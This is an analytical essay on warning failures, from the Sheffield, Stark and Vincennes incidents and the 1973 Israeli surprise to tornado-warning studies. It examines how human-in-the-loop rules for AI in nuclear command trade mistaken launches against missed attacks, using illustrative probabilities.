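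Past false alarms did not make inaction inevitable, since Glasgow's crew reacted despite being in the same fleet as Sheffield's and having the same few minutes. But Glasgow's operators had seen the aircraft on their own equipment, while Sheffield's had only another ship's report. Leaders who receive a nuclear warning, like Sheffield's crew, have to rely on a detection they did not make themselves.

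According to Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, the attack killed 20 of Sheffield's crew and injured 26. The board thought that quick and correct reactions "might" have foiled the attack. That judgment is cautious, since chaff does not always work, but firing it on a false alarm would have done almost no harm.

In 2001 the government was still refusing to publish the inquiry's papers, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* dates the full report's declassification to September 2017. Governments keep both missed and false warnings secret, and the missed ones may be more embarrassing.

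### From USS Stark to USS Vincennes

In May 1987, Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was on patrol. On the 17th, an American radar plane tracked an Iraqi jet flying south and passed its position to the frigate USS Stark. The ship's own radar detected the jet about 70 miles away, roughly ten minutes before the first missile hit.

Nobody aboard the USS Stark doubted the sensors. The crew knew what the aircraft was and where it was, but not what its pilot intended. Iraqi pilots often flew that way to hunt tankers and had not attacked an American warship before. According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, a radio operator asked whether to warn the pilot off, and the officer in charge told him to wait, expecting the jet to turn away, but it turned towards the ship. By the time the crew sent a warning, the first missile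 was already in the air and the ship's anti-missile gun was on standby. Two Exocets struck the ship and killed 37 sailors.

A better classifier would have helped very little, because the crew had already identified the aircraft correctly. A nuclear warning could produce the same kind of doubt if the president believed the missiles were real but thought they might be part of a test, a demonstration or an attack on someone else.

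The captain lost his command and left the Navy with a reprimand. The Navy also revised its rules for the Gulf to stress that captains did not have to let an opponent fire first.

Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that both airliners and fighters used. The crew decided it was an F-14 fighter coming to attack and fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

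Kahn and colleagues cite this case as the rejection of a correct computer identification. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a less clear-cut account. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a military code, though that code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort what was on their screens. The crew members had not decided that the computer was unreliable.

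The Vincennes crew acted against their system's data, which were right. If they had relied more on the machine, 290 people would probably have lived. The case shows that disregarding a machine can lead to over-reaction, though the idea sounds odd in the abstract.

The captain of the Vincennes may have reacted too fast because the Stark's captain had reacted too slowly. The revised rules and the penalties both support this. Failing to react had ended the career of the Stark's captain, while the Navy did not discipline the captain of the Vincennes. Omission bias would predict the opposite, a harsher penalty for acting. Officers in the Gulf in 1988 had good reason to think that the Navy would blame them more for waiting.

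But much else had changed since the attack on the Stark. The American and Iranian navies had fought a day-long battle in April 1988, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the Vincennes was already in a fight. The frigate USS Sides offers a partial comparison. It was nearby, under the same rules and with the same memory of the Stark, and its captain followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The attack on the Stark probably made crews across the fleet more willing to fire, but that alone does not explain why the Vincennes fired.

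A general instruction to fire sooner was dangerous because the action threshold depends on what a mistaken shot would destroy. Suppose a captain counts only lives, and expects an attack to kill 37 people, as on the Stark. If a mistaken shot would destroy a fighter with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/(2 + 37), or 5 per cent. If it would destroy an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold is 290/(290 + 37), or 89 per cent. Captains got a vivid idea of M, the loss from failing to act, from the attack on the Stark, but they learned nothing from it about F, the loss from acting by mistake, which was more than a hundred times greater for an airliner than for a fighter.

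### A false report that almost led to a boarding

In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, during the war with Iran, based on a false intelligence finding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account relies on four anonymous sources.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined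 the report more closely and discovered the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has published how much the analyst checked. The description fits the officials who ordered the operation less well, since they apparently did not know at first that AI had been involved. They trusted a familiar kind of document, and the reformatting had removed the one clue that might have made them question the source's reliability. Training them to be wary of AI would therefore not have helped unless someone had labelled the report.

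Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out where their data came from. AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the data's origin. Officials familiar with the systems also said the government had no single standard for checking what AI produces, according to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

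The check worked because a ship is slow and the boarding party could wait. If the same report had described missiles in flight, officials would have had only minutes to trace its origin. Nobody outside the government knows how many AI-assisted reports were correct, or how many correct ones officials ignored, so the case doesn't show which error is more common.

### Israel's warning in October 1973

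Israel's leaders had days to react in October 1973, far longer than the minutes that the commanders of Sheffield and Stark had. Early that month, Egypt and Syria massed troops along their ceasefire lines with Israel, and the Soviet Union suddenly flew out the families of its advisers. Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely. Before dawn on 6 October, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from London that a highly placed Egyptian source expected an attack that day, around sunset. The attack began at about two in the afternoon.

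Israel relied on reservists for most of its army, so the delay mattered a great deal. When the attack began, fewer than 500 soldiers were holding the forts along the Suez Canal. Israel eventually pushed both armies back, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died. Earlier mobilisation would probably have saved many of them, and might have persuaded Egypt and Syria to call off the attack.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed much of the failure on an assumption that intelligence officers called "the Concept". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Some of this came from good sources and had once been accurate. But officers who firmly believed it could explain away almost any troop movement as an exercise.

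They also remembered May 1973, when Israel received warnings of an attack and its chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered an expensive partial mobilisation. No attack came. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had predicted there would be no war, and the outcome strengthened his reputation.

Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, explains why such an episode is hard to learn from. If a country mobilises and the enemy then cancels its attack, the warning was correct but looks false, so a count of false alarms will include some warnings that worked. Zeira's success in May might have come from good judgment, or Egypt might never have been ready to attack, or Israel's preparations might have helped to put the attack off.

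On the morning of 6 October, Prime Minister Golda Meir accepted that war was coming. She approved a large mobilisation but refused Elazar's proposal for a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she wanted American support and did not want anyone to think that Israel had started the war. Her refusal hurt Israel in the first days of fighting, but it may have been the right decision, because the United States later sent large quantities of arms.

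Scholars disagree about what usually allows surprise attacks to succeed. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) argued that the important signals were available before the Japanese attack but were buried in "noise", the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. If so, better analysis, perhaps with AI, should help. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) placed more weight on how leaders respond to a warning. They debate it, worry about provoking the enemy, and put off costly preparations until they are surer. Software that raised the estimated probability of attack from 60 to 80 per cent would not settle those debates.

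A weakness of this literature is that it mostly studies failures. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl (2013) compared failures with successes and found that leaders tended to act when a warning was specific and they already trusted the people who supplied it. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers predicted a Japanese attack on Midway, an island in the Pacific. To confirm the target, they had the base there send an uncoded message about a water shortage, and soon read a Japanese message reporting that the target was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted his intelligence officers and sent his carriers in time. A warning that missiles had been detected would be highly specific, but a president would have had little opportunity to build such trust in the system that produced it.

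### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

Israel's response to the May 1973 mobilisation resembles the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false. Responding somewhat less is rational under Bayes' rule, because frequent false alarms make each new alarm less likely to be true. People err when they stop taking precautions that are still worthwhile at the lower probability.

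Researchers have measured the effect in fields where true warnings are common enough to count. Three studies examine American tornado warnings: *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015), and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). *Public Response to Government Alerts Saves Lives During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examines air-raid alerts. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examines software that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close.

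| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties from US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries |
| Trainor and colleagues | Survey of 804 people | People in counties with more false warnings were less likely to take protective action |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys, 4,162 people in the south-eastern US | A county's actual share of false warnings did not predict protective action |
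| Van Dijcke and colleagues | More than 3,000 alerts, location data from 17 million devices | People sought shelter quickly, but their response weakened over time |
| Wickens and colleagues | 495 alerts, 45% of them false | Centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond more slowly |

The tornado results conflict. Simmons and Sutter found that an area with a false-warning share one standard deviation above average would have 112 to 129 deaths where an average area would have 100. However, their data don't show whether the people who died had ignored a warning. Places with many false warnings may also differ in ways the statistics don't fully capture, such as how well homes withstand a storm.

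Lim and colleagues found that residents did not know how often their local warnings were false, and generally overestimated their accuracy. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Trainor and colleagues also found no link between the actual share of false warnings and the share people believed were false, even though behaviour differed between counties. If people don't know how often warnings are wrong, it is hard to see how distrust could explain that difference. Surveys also rely on people's accounts of what they did or would do, which may be braver or more prudent than their actual behaviour.

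In Ukraine, the researchers could observe people's actual movements. They estimated that sheltering prevented 35 to 45 per cent of the civilian casualties that would otherwise have occurred, and that people could have avoided a further 8 to 15 per cent of casualties later in the war if they had kept responding as they did at first. Changes in the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline in response. People responded least when they had lived under a state of emergency for a long time, so they seem to have grown tired of sheltering rather than concluded that the alerts were wrong.

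The air-traffic study is the most reassuring about professionals. The share of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 per cent between control centres, yet controllers at the centres with the highest shares handled true alerts as well as the others did. They had often redirected an aircraft before the software gave any alert. They could check each alert against their own radar display, so they didn't need to judge it by how often the software had been wrong before.

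A simple calculation suggests why the effect is often weak. Suppose being caught outside in a tornado is 1,000 times as bad as having to shelter. Sheltering is then worthwhile if the chance of a tornado is above about 0.1 per cent. When three-quarters of warnings are false, the chance is 25 per cent, and when nine-tenths are false it is still 10 per cent, so someone who weighed the harms this way would shelter in both cases. A step with a high threshold is far more sensitive to false alarms. If launching missiles requires a 99 per cent chance of attack, an increase in the share of false alarms from 1 to 2 per cent would rule it out.

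### From ships and storms to a nuclear alarm

Tyler and the officers of Sheffield and Stark could have made a telephone call, fired chaff or radioed a pilot. These steps were easy, and none would have killed anyone if the warning had been false. The nuclear equivalents are convening an emergency conference, moving the president and dispersing the bombers. The naval and Hawaiian cases are good evidence that people neglect such steps when they think an alarm is probably false. These cases do not support launching missiles sooner, which would be more like firing on the aircraft, as the Vincennes did.

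These cases also provide no basis for estimating how often people ignore correct warnings. Historians study Opana because bombs followed the radar report. Nobody records the times when an officer told a radar crew not to worry and the aircraft turned out to be friendly, and an attack that fails because the defenders were ready attracts fewer inquiries. The record therefore consists mostly of correct warnings that people mishandled, which makes it no more representative than the nuclear record.

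The field measurements are harder to apply to nuclear alarms, which are rare and have all been false so far. In the tornado and air-traffic data, between a quarter and more than half of the warnings were true, so people had seen the systems give correct warnings. No study covers a system whose alarms have all been false, and that record could reduce trust much more. High-level nuclear alarms are too infrequent to cause a president the weariness seen in Ukraine, though a duty officer who joins several routine conferences a day might feel it.

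Duty officers with access to raw sensor data resemble the air-traffic controllers, who could check each alert themselves. Presidents are more like Tyler, because they would face an unfamiliar procedure, probably for the first time, and would depend on what someone told them by telephone.

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy could question survivors, change its rules and become readier to fire. It then learned from the Vincennes that it could also be too ready. Nuclear organisations have had only false alarms to learn from, and Strategic Air Command responded to those of 1980 by demanding better evidence. Commanders have never had a missed attack as a reason to accept weaker evidence, and after one they might have no chance to apply the lesson.

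## What changing the human-in-the-loop rule does to each error

Governments have mostly responded to AI in nuclear forces by promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This kind of human-in-the-loop rule can prevent a launch on a false alarm, but it also means that someone may reject a correct alarm or respond to it too late.

### What governments have promised

The American promise began as a minor addition to a policy document. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out using AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department staff found the idea odd but let it through because they had bigger disputes to settle. It became the human-in-the-loop sentence in the 2022 nuclear posture review, and Britain and France adopted versions later that year.

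The United States took about two more years to get a similar but narrower statement from China, which Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting and that he wouldn't call this an agreement.

Congress declared in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This principle concerns the last step, after the president has already believed or doubted the warning. Su and colleagues also describe a 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, to ban federal spending on using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon.

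Russia has made no comparable promise. In December 2024, the commander of its land-based missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which is a judgment about today's technology. India was silent for longer, but in October 2026 its representative told the United Nations that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

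The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems on 1 December 2025. It demands "human control and oversight" of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which the systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the main paragraphs.

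The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), although the first three had each made a similar promise of their own. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained. American diplomats had objected that a companion resolution on military AI might lead to "a global governance regime". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, attributes the US vote on the nuclear resolution to the same outlook.

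Diplomacy in 2026 hasn't closed this gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In June, governments met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted their conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

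### What the promises leave open

These texts specify who decides, but not how much that person should trust the machine, how long they have to respond, or what happens if they don't respond.

They also allow AI in the warning itself. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control, and expects AI to be very useful for early warning. In McGuire's view, the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. But McGuire also says that "once nuclear weapons start flying either way, all bets are off", and expects people to delegate many later decisions, some of them perhaps to AI. This is one former official's opinion, but if governments share it, the promise of human control is weaker for answering a correct warning of nuclear attack than for starting a nuclear war.

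Negotiators have gone further on conventional weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report that says operators need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings to use judgment, and must be able to interrupt it. Su and colleagues find that states have not yet worked out which nuclear actions must stay under human control. They also cite experts who think promises without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

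That criticism goes a little too far, because the promise, if kept, does rule out one dangerous arrangement, in which software can launch missiles by itself. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons have a different objection. They say that praising human control may make a human decision to use the weapons look legitimate. Because of this objection, the United States left a sentence on human control out of its 2023 declaration on military AI.

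### Why no rule can remove both errors

A machine either reports an attack or doesn't, and a person answers yes, answers no, or fails to answer in time, which makes six combinations. A rule on human control determines which of these lead to action. If each combination can occur whether or not there is an attack, any rule that leads to action in some combinations but not others will sometimes cause mistaken action and sometimes a missed attack. A government can eliminate mistaken action only by never acting, which means missing every real attack. It can eliminate missed attacks only by always acting, even when there is no attack.

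This argument assumes that the machine makes both kinds of mistake, a safe assumption for any warning based on heat and radar echoes. Nuclear explosions on a country's own territory would be nearly conclusive evidence of an attack. A government that waits for them almost eliminates the risk of responding to a false alarm, but it accepts all the losses that come from waiting.

It also assumes that people make both kinds of mistake, as the West Point cadets did.

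A human-in-the-loop rule can change people's judgments as well as combine them with the machine's output, so the assumption that it only combines them is the one most open to challenge. An officer who must record a judgment before seeing the software's report may examine the raw data more carefully, while one who knows that three other people will check the answer may be less careful. Rules can therefore make people better or worse at recognising an attack, but they can't make them perfect.

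The argument shows only that some of each error will remain, not that reducing one always increases the other or that the trade-off is bad.

### Requiring a person to confirm

Suppose a machine reports 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless events. An operator confirms 90 per cent of its true alarms and 10 per cent of its false ones. If action requires both the alarm and the confirmation, the two rates multiply:

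- attacks that lead to action: 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1 per cent
- harmless events that lead to action: 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.01 per cent

The table compares this with four other cases. In two of them, the operator misses the deadline 30 per cent of the time. In the last, the operator always answers but trusts the machine more, confirming 99 per cent of true alarms and 50 per cent of false ones. All the numbers are illustrative.

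| Rule | Attacks acted on | Attacks missed | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts alone | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| The operator must confirm | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| 30% unanswered, and no answer means no action | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0.007% |
| 30% unanswered, and no answer means action | 92.1% | 7.9% | 0.037% |
| A more trusting operator must confirm | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.05% |

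Requiring human confirmation cuts mistaken actions to a tenth and makes missed attacks about eleven times as common. Whether this is a good trade depends on the base rate of attacks. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 suspicious events are attacks. The machine alone would act on 99 attacks and about 100 harmless events. With confirmation, about 89 attacks and 10 harmless events would lead to action. The rule would therefore prevent 90 mistaken actions and cause 10 more missed attacks.

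Whether the operator should have a veto also depends on the action. An alarm from this machine multiplies the odds of attack by 990, and the operator's rejection divides them by nine, so a rejected alarm still multiplies them by 110. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of attack is then about 10 per cent. Launching missiles on a 10 per cent chance would be reckless, so the operator should have a veto over a launch. But 10 per cent is far above the 1 per cent threshold for dispersing bombers, so giving the operator a veto over that step would be a mistake.

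In a grave crisis, a human veto could be wrong even for missiles. If the base rate of attack were 1 in 10, the chance of attack would still be 92 per cent after a human rejected the alarm. That is just above the 90.9 per cent threshold for launching that applies when a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a missed response.

### When nobody answers in time

During the India-Pakistan conflict in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. If a rule requires a senior person's approval within that time, that person will often not answer in time.

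If no answer means no action, the operator in the example acts on only 62.4 per cent of attacks. Most of the missed attacks are then missed because the operator answers too late, not because the operator doubts the warning. Mistaken action also falls slightly, to 0.007 per cent, because the operator has fewer chances to confirm false alarms.

If no answer means action, the figures are 92.1 per cent and 0.037 per cent. This rule catches more attacks than an operator who always answers, because an absent operator never rejects a true alarm. It is only a thought experiment. For nuclear missiles, a broken telephone line would have the same effect as a launch order, and an enemy or a third country could start a war by jamming the line. The rule would also conflict with the promises about human control. Something close to it has existed for steps that commanders can reverse. In June 1980, Strategic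 Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft before anyone had confirmed the alarm.

The 30 per cent figure assumes that people fail to answer equally often in real attacks and false alarms. But a real attack might kill the person or cut the connection. Suppose nobody answers in 60 per cent of real attacks but only 10 per cent of false alarms. If no answer means no action, the government acts on only 36 per cent of attacks. If no answer means action, the government acts on 95 per cent of attacks and 0.019 per cent of harmless events, so this default looks better on both measures than it did with equal rates.

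That happens because silence now counts as evidence of an attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, on similar reasoning, so that it could still retaliate if an attack silenced its leaders. Public accounts describe officers, rather than the machine, taking the last step toward launch. The danger is that one fault might both create a false alarm and cut off the person who could have rejected it.

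### Giving the decision to someone else

American presidents also once addressed this problem by delegating launch authority to senior officers, which strategists call predelegation. Feaver and Geers quote instructions, based on an authorisation President Eisenhower gave in May 1957, that allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. As many as seven senior commanders held such authority from Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's.

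If, in the example, a deputy with the same judgment answers whenever the first operator fails to, the government acts on 89.1 per cent of attacks and 0.01 per cent of harmless events, as if the first operator had always answered. Without a deputy, it loses more than a third of the true alarms. If the deputy is the more trusting operator, the figures rise to 91.8 per cent and 0.022 per cent, so the choice of deputy affects both errors.

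General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviet Union massing its bombers for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Instructions meant for cases where the president could not respond in time might have gone to a commander prepared to strike before an attack had begun.

Mistaken action also becomes more likely when more people can act alone. If any one of seven officers could act alone, and each independently believed one false alarm in ten, at least one of them would act on about half of the false alarms. If two operators like the first one must instead agree, mistaken action falls to 0.001 per cent, but the government misses almost 20 per cent of attacks.

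Feaver and Geers give arguments for and against predelegation. It costs almost nothing, defeats an enemy's attempt to paralyse the country by killing its leaders, and lets the president take back control once communications return. It also avoids relying on the legal line of succession, which might move too slowly and includes few officials who would know how to run a nuclear war. But nobody can foresee the circumstances well enough to write precise instructions, and an officer with freedom to interpret them may not do what the president would have wanted. Secrecy is also a problem, because an enemy must know something about the arrangement for it to deter an attack, but could exploit too much detail.

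The case was stronger for defensive weapons. In the 1950s, the United States had nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down bombers. These missiles would have exploded mostly over American and Canadian territory. A commander had only a short time to use them, so the loss from hesitating would have been large. Firing them by mistake would have been terrible, but less likely to start a nuclear war than a strike on the Soviet Union.

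By 1968, President Johnson's advisers wanted to narrow the instructions for responding to an attack if the president was dead or missing. Under the existing plan, some attacks could have led to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. The advisers recommended allowing a response against one country alone and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. They were trying to reduce over-reaction to a real attack, which a rule about who may give the order does not address.

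Feaver and Geers cite reports of a 1976 plan to revoke some or all of these delegations, well before the date Blair gives for their end. The record can't show how the change affected either error, because no commander ever used the authority in response to a warning.

### The same rule with a more trusting operator

The second and last rows of the table have the same rule, under which nothing happens unless a human approves. But the more trusting operator misses 2.0 per cent of attacks instead of 10.9 per cent, and acts on five times as many harmless events. A government could truthfully say that a person was in control in both cases.

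The two operators are almost equally good at telling true alarms from false ones, with a d′ (signal detection theory's measure of this ability) of about 2.6 for the sceptical operator and 2.3 for the trusting one. They differ mainly in how much evidence they need before acting on a warning. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a missed response, the sceptical operator does less harm when the base rate is below about 4 per cent, and the trusting operator does less harm when it is higher.

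If an operator confirms everything, the machine is in effect acting alone, as in the first row. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system used in Gaza, although the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli experiments with a replica targeting system found no automation bias, so the report doesn't establish that soldiers generally behave this way. But it describes how a human-in-the-loop rule can stop preventing mistakes while it is still formally in force.

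### When a person can reduce both errors

A person with information the machine lacks can make the whole system better at recognising attacks. This is the best reason for keeping people in the loop, but the simple confirmation rule makes poor use of that information. Under that rule, operators see only events the machine has already reported, so they can never catch an attack it missed.

Suppose instead that the operator judges each event independently, with the same 90 and 10 per cent rates as before. The operator then acts on weaker evidence from the machine if they think the event is an attack, and needs stronger evidence if they think it is harmless. With bell-shaped curves for attacks and harmless events, and with the two judgments weighted by Bayes' rule, missed attacks fall from 1 to 0.56 per cent and mistaken action falls from 0.1 to 0.058 per cent.

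The same operator whose veto made missed attacks eleven times as common now nearly halves both errors. Because the machine's evidence is very strong, this works only if the operator sometimes acts against their own first impression. The radiologists whom Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied had trouble doing this and gave the AI too little weight. A president would also have to approve a launch that their own reading of the evidence does not support, which few people would want.

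The gain depends on the operator having independent evidence. During the false alarms of 1980, officers could compare the computer's display with data directly from the sensors. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion can judge it only by how much they trust the machine in general. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) similarly argues that human control over the final decision may not be enough and that decision makers should always be able to check an AI against other sources.

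The operator also needs time to use that evidence. On Blair's timetable, radars confirm a missile attack 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so before then an operator may have little evidence to check the satellite report against. AI might help by processing the data sooner, or it might lead governments to expect faster answers. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto accepted that AI could identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave people less time to deliberate.

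Finally, the operator must not make the same mistakes as the machine. Suppose tests show that an operator wrongly confirms 10 per cent of ordinary harmless events. The few harmless events that trigger the machine's false alarms probably look a lot like missiles, so the operator may wrongly confirm 60 per cent of them. Requiring confirmation would then cut the rate of mistaken action only from 0.1 to 0.06 per cent. Testers would discover this only by measuring the operator on the machine's false alarms.

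Bad data can cause the same problem. Keating writes that an American strike on an Iranian school in 2026, which killed more than 150 people, probably resulted from outdated data in the military's Maven targeting system. If the people who approved the target relied on the same data, their approval was hardly an independent check. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

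### How well people and AI work together

Experiments in other fields suggest that the gain is hard to achieve. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. Teams of people and AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Most of these tasks were nothing like a nuclear alarm, but the pattern fits the arithmetic, because a person who is much less accurate than a machine has to overrule it very selectively to improve on its decisions.

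Results from breast-cancer screening are more encouraging. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report on MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI scored the scans, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI-supported group, with almost no difference in false alarms. So a team can reduce one error without noticeably increasing the other.

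The radiologists had advantages that a warning crew would lack. They could examine the scan themselves, they had time, and women with suspicious scans went on to further tests before anyone treated them. They also saw real cancers regularly, about five or six in every thousand women. A warning crew has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so nobody can measure how often it would wrongly overrule the software.

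This gap in knowledge matters more as the software improves. If the imaginary machine's false-alarm rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, requiring confirmation would prevent 9 mistaken actions in 100,000 harmless events instead of 90, but the sceptical operator would still reject one true alarm in ten.

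## Changes that could reduce both errors

Some measures change the stakes, the deadline or the evidence, which rules about who must approve a launch do not. A government can order a response it can still cancel, build forces and communications that would lose less if it waited to respond, or give its officers better evidence. Most of these measures are only proposals, although engineers have tested software that filters out false missile tracks.

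### An order that takes effect later

Winnefeld's proposal, "decide under attack", would let a president who was unsure about a warning order a response that would begin a few hours later. The response would use submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off at once and any silo missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president. A president who was certain could still launch immediately.

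The table applies the proposal to Winnefeld's four cases.

| Case | Without the option | With a delayed order |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, and the president would have held back | A close call | A close call, with a small risk that nobody can cancel the order |
| No attack, and the president would have launched | A nuclear attack by mistake | The president cancels the order |
| Real attack, and the president would have held back | Perhaps no response, if the president dies | A response, even if the president dies |
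| Real attack, and the president would have launched | An immediate response | A later response with fewer silo missiles, which a surviving president can change |

In the first case, the option would leave a strike pending when the president would otherwise have rightly done nothing, so Winnefeld's claim that it would improve the outcome in all four cases is too strong. But a president can't know which case applies, and the improvement in the second and third could easily be worth the risk in the first.

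Winnefeld concedes one way the plan could fail. A false warning could lead the president to give the delayed order, and then the whole command system could break down, or the president could be incapacitated with no successor at hand. Nobody would cancel the order, and the United States would start a nuclear war hours after a false alarm. Winnefeld considers the chance of all this happening minuscule.

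That may be true in peacetime, when a false alarm and a breakdown would probably be unrelated. But Falcone and colleagues, who support the plan, acknowledge that an adversary might fake a warning on several systems and then disrupt communications. A president is also most likely to believe a false warning during a conventional war. Chambers and colleagues say many command links would probably already be under attack in such a war.

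Falcone and colleagues reply that after a false warning the country is undamaged, so the president has hours to find another way to send the cancellation. This argument is persuasive for a broken telephone line but less so for a submarine that has received the order and then lost contact. Easier cancellation also creates a new weakness, because an enemy that really had attacked could try to forge a cancellation.

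In the formula, the action threshold depends heavily on whether an order can be cancelled. Suppose a mistaken nuclear attack causes a loss of 1,000, and leaving a delayed order in place prevents a loss of 10 if the reported attack is real.

| Chance that nobody can cancel after a false alarm | Chance of attack needed to justify the delayed order |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
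| Certain, as with an immediate launch | 99% |

If a strike order could be reliably cancelled, a president could sensibly give one on quite weak evidence. Winnefeld gives no figure for how reliable cancellation would be. A president who wrongly assumed that cancelling would be easy might order strikes too readily, or choose larger ones.

Falcone and colleagues would let the president choose which forces to prepare, for example readying the submarines and silo missiles but keeping the bombers on the ground, where they are less likely to alarm anyone. They would also delay the response until more sensors confirmed the attack or warheads had landed. In their imagined example, a sergeant who receives an alarm could then take extra time to verify it. But the president would still need a fast report in order to leave Washington and be able to give the delayed order.

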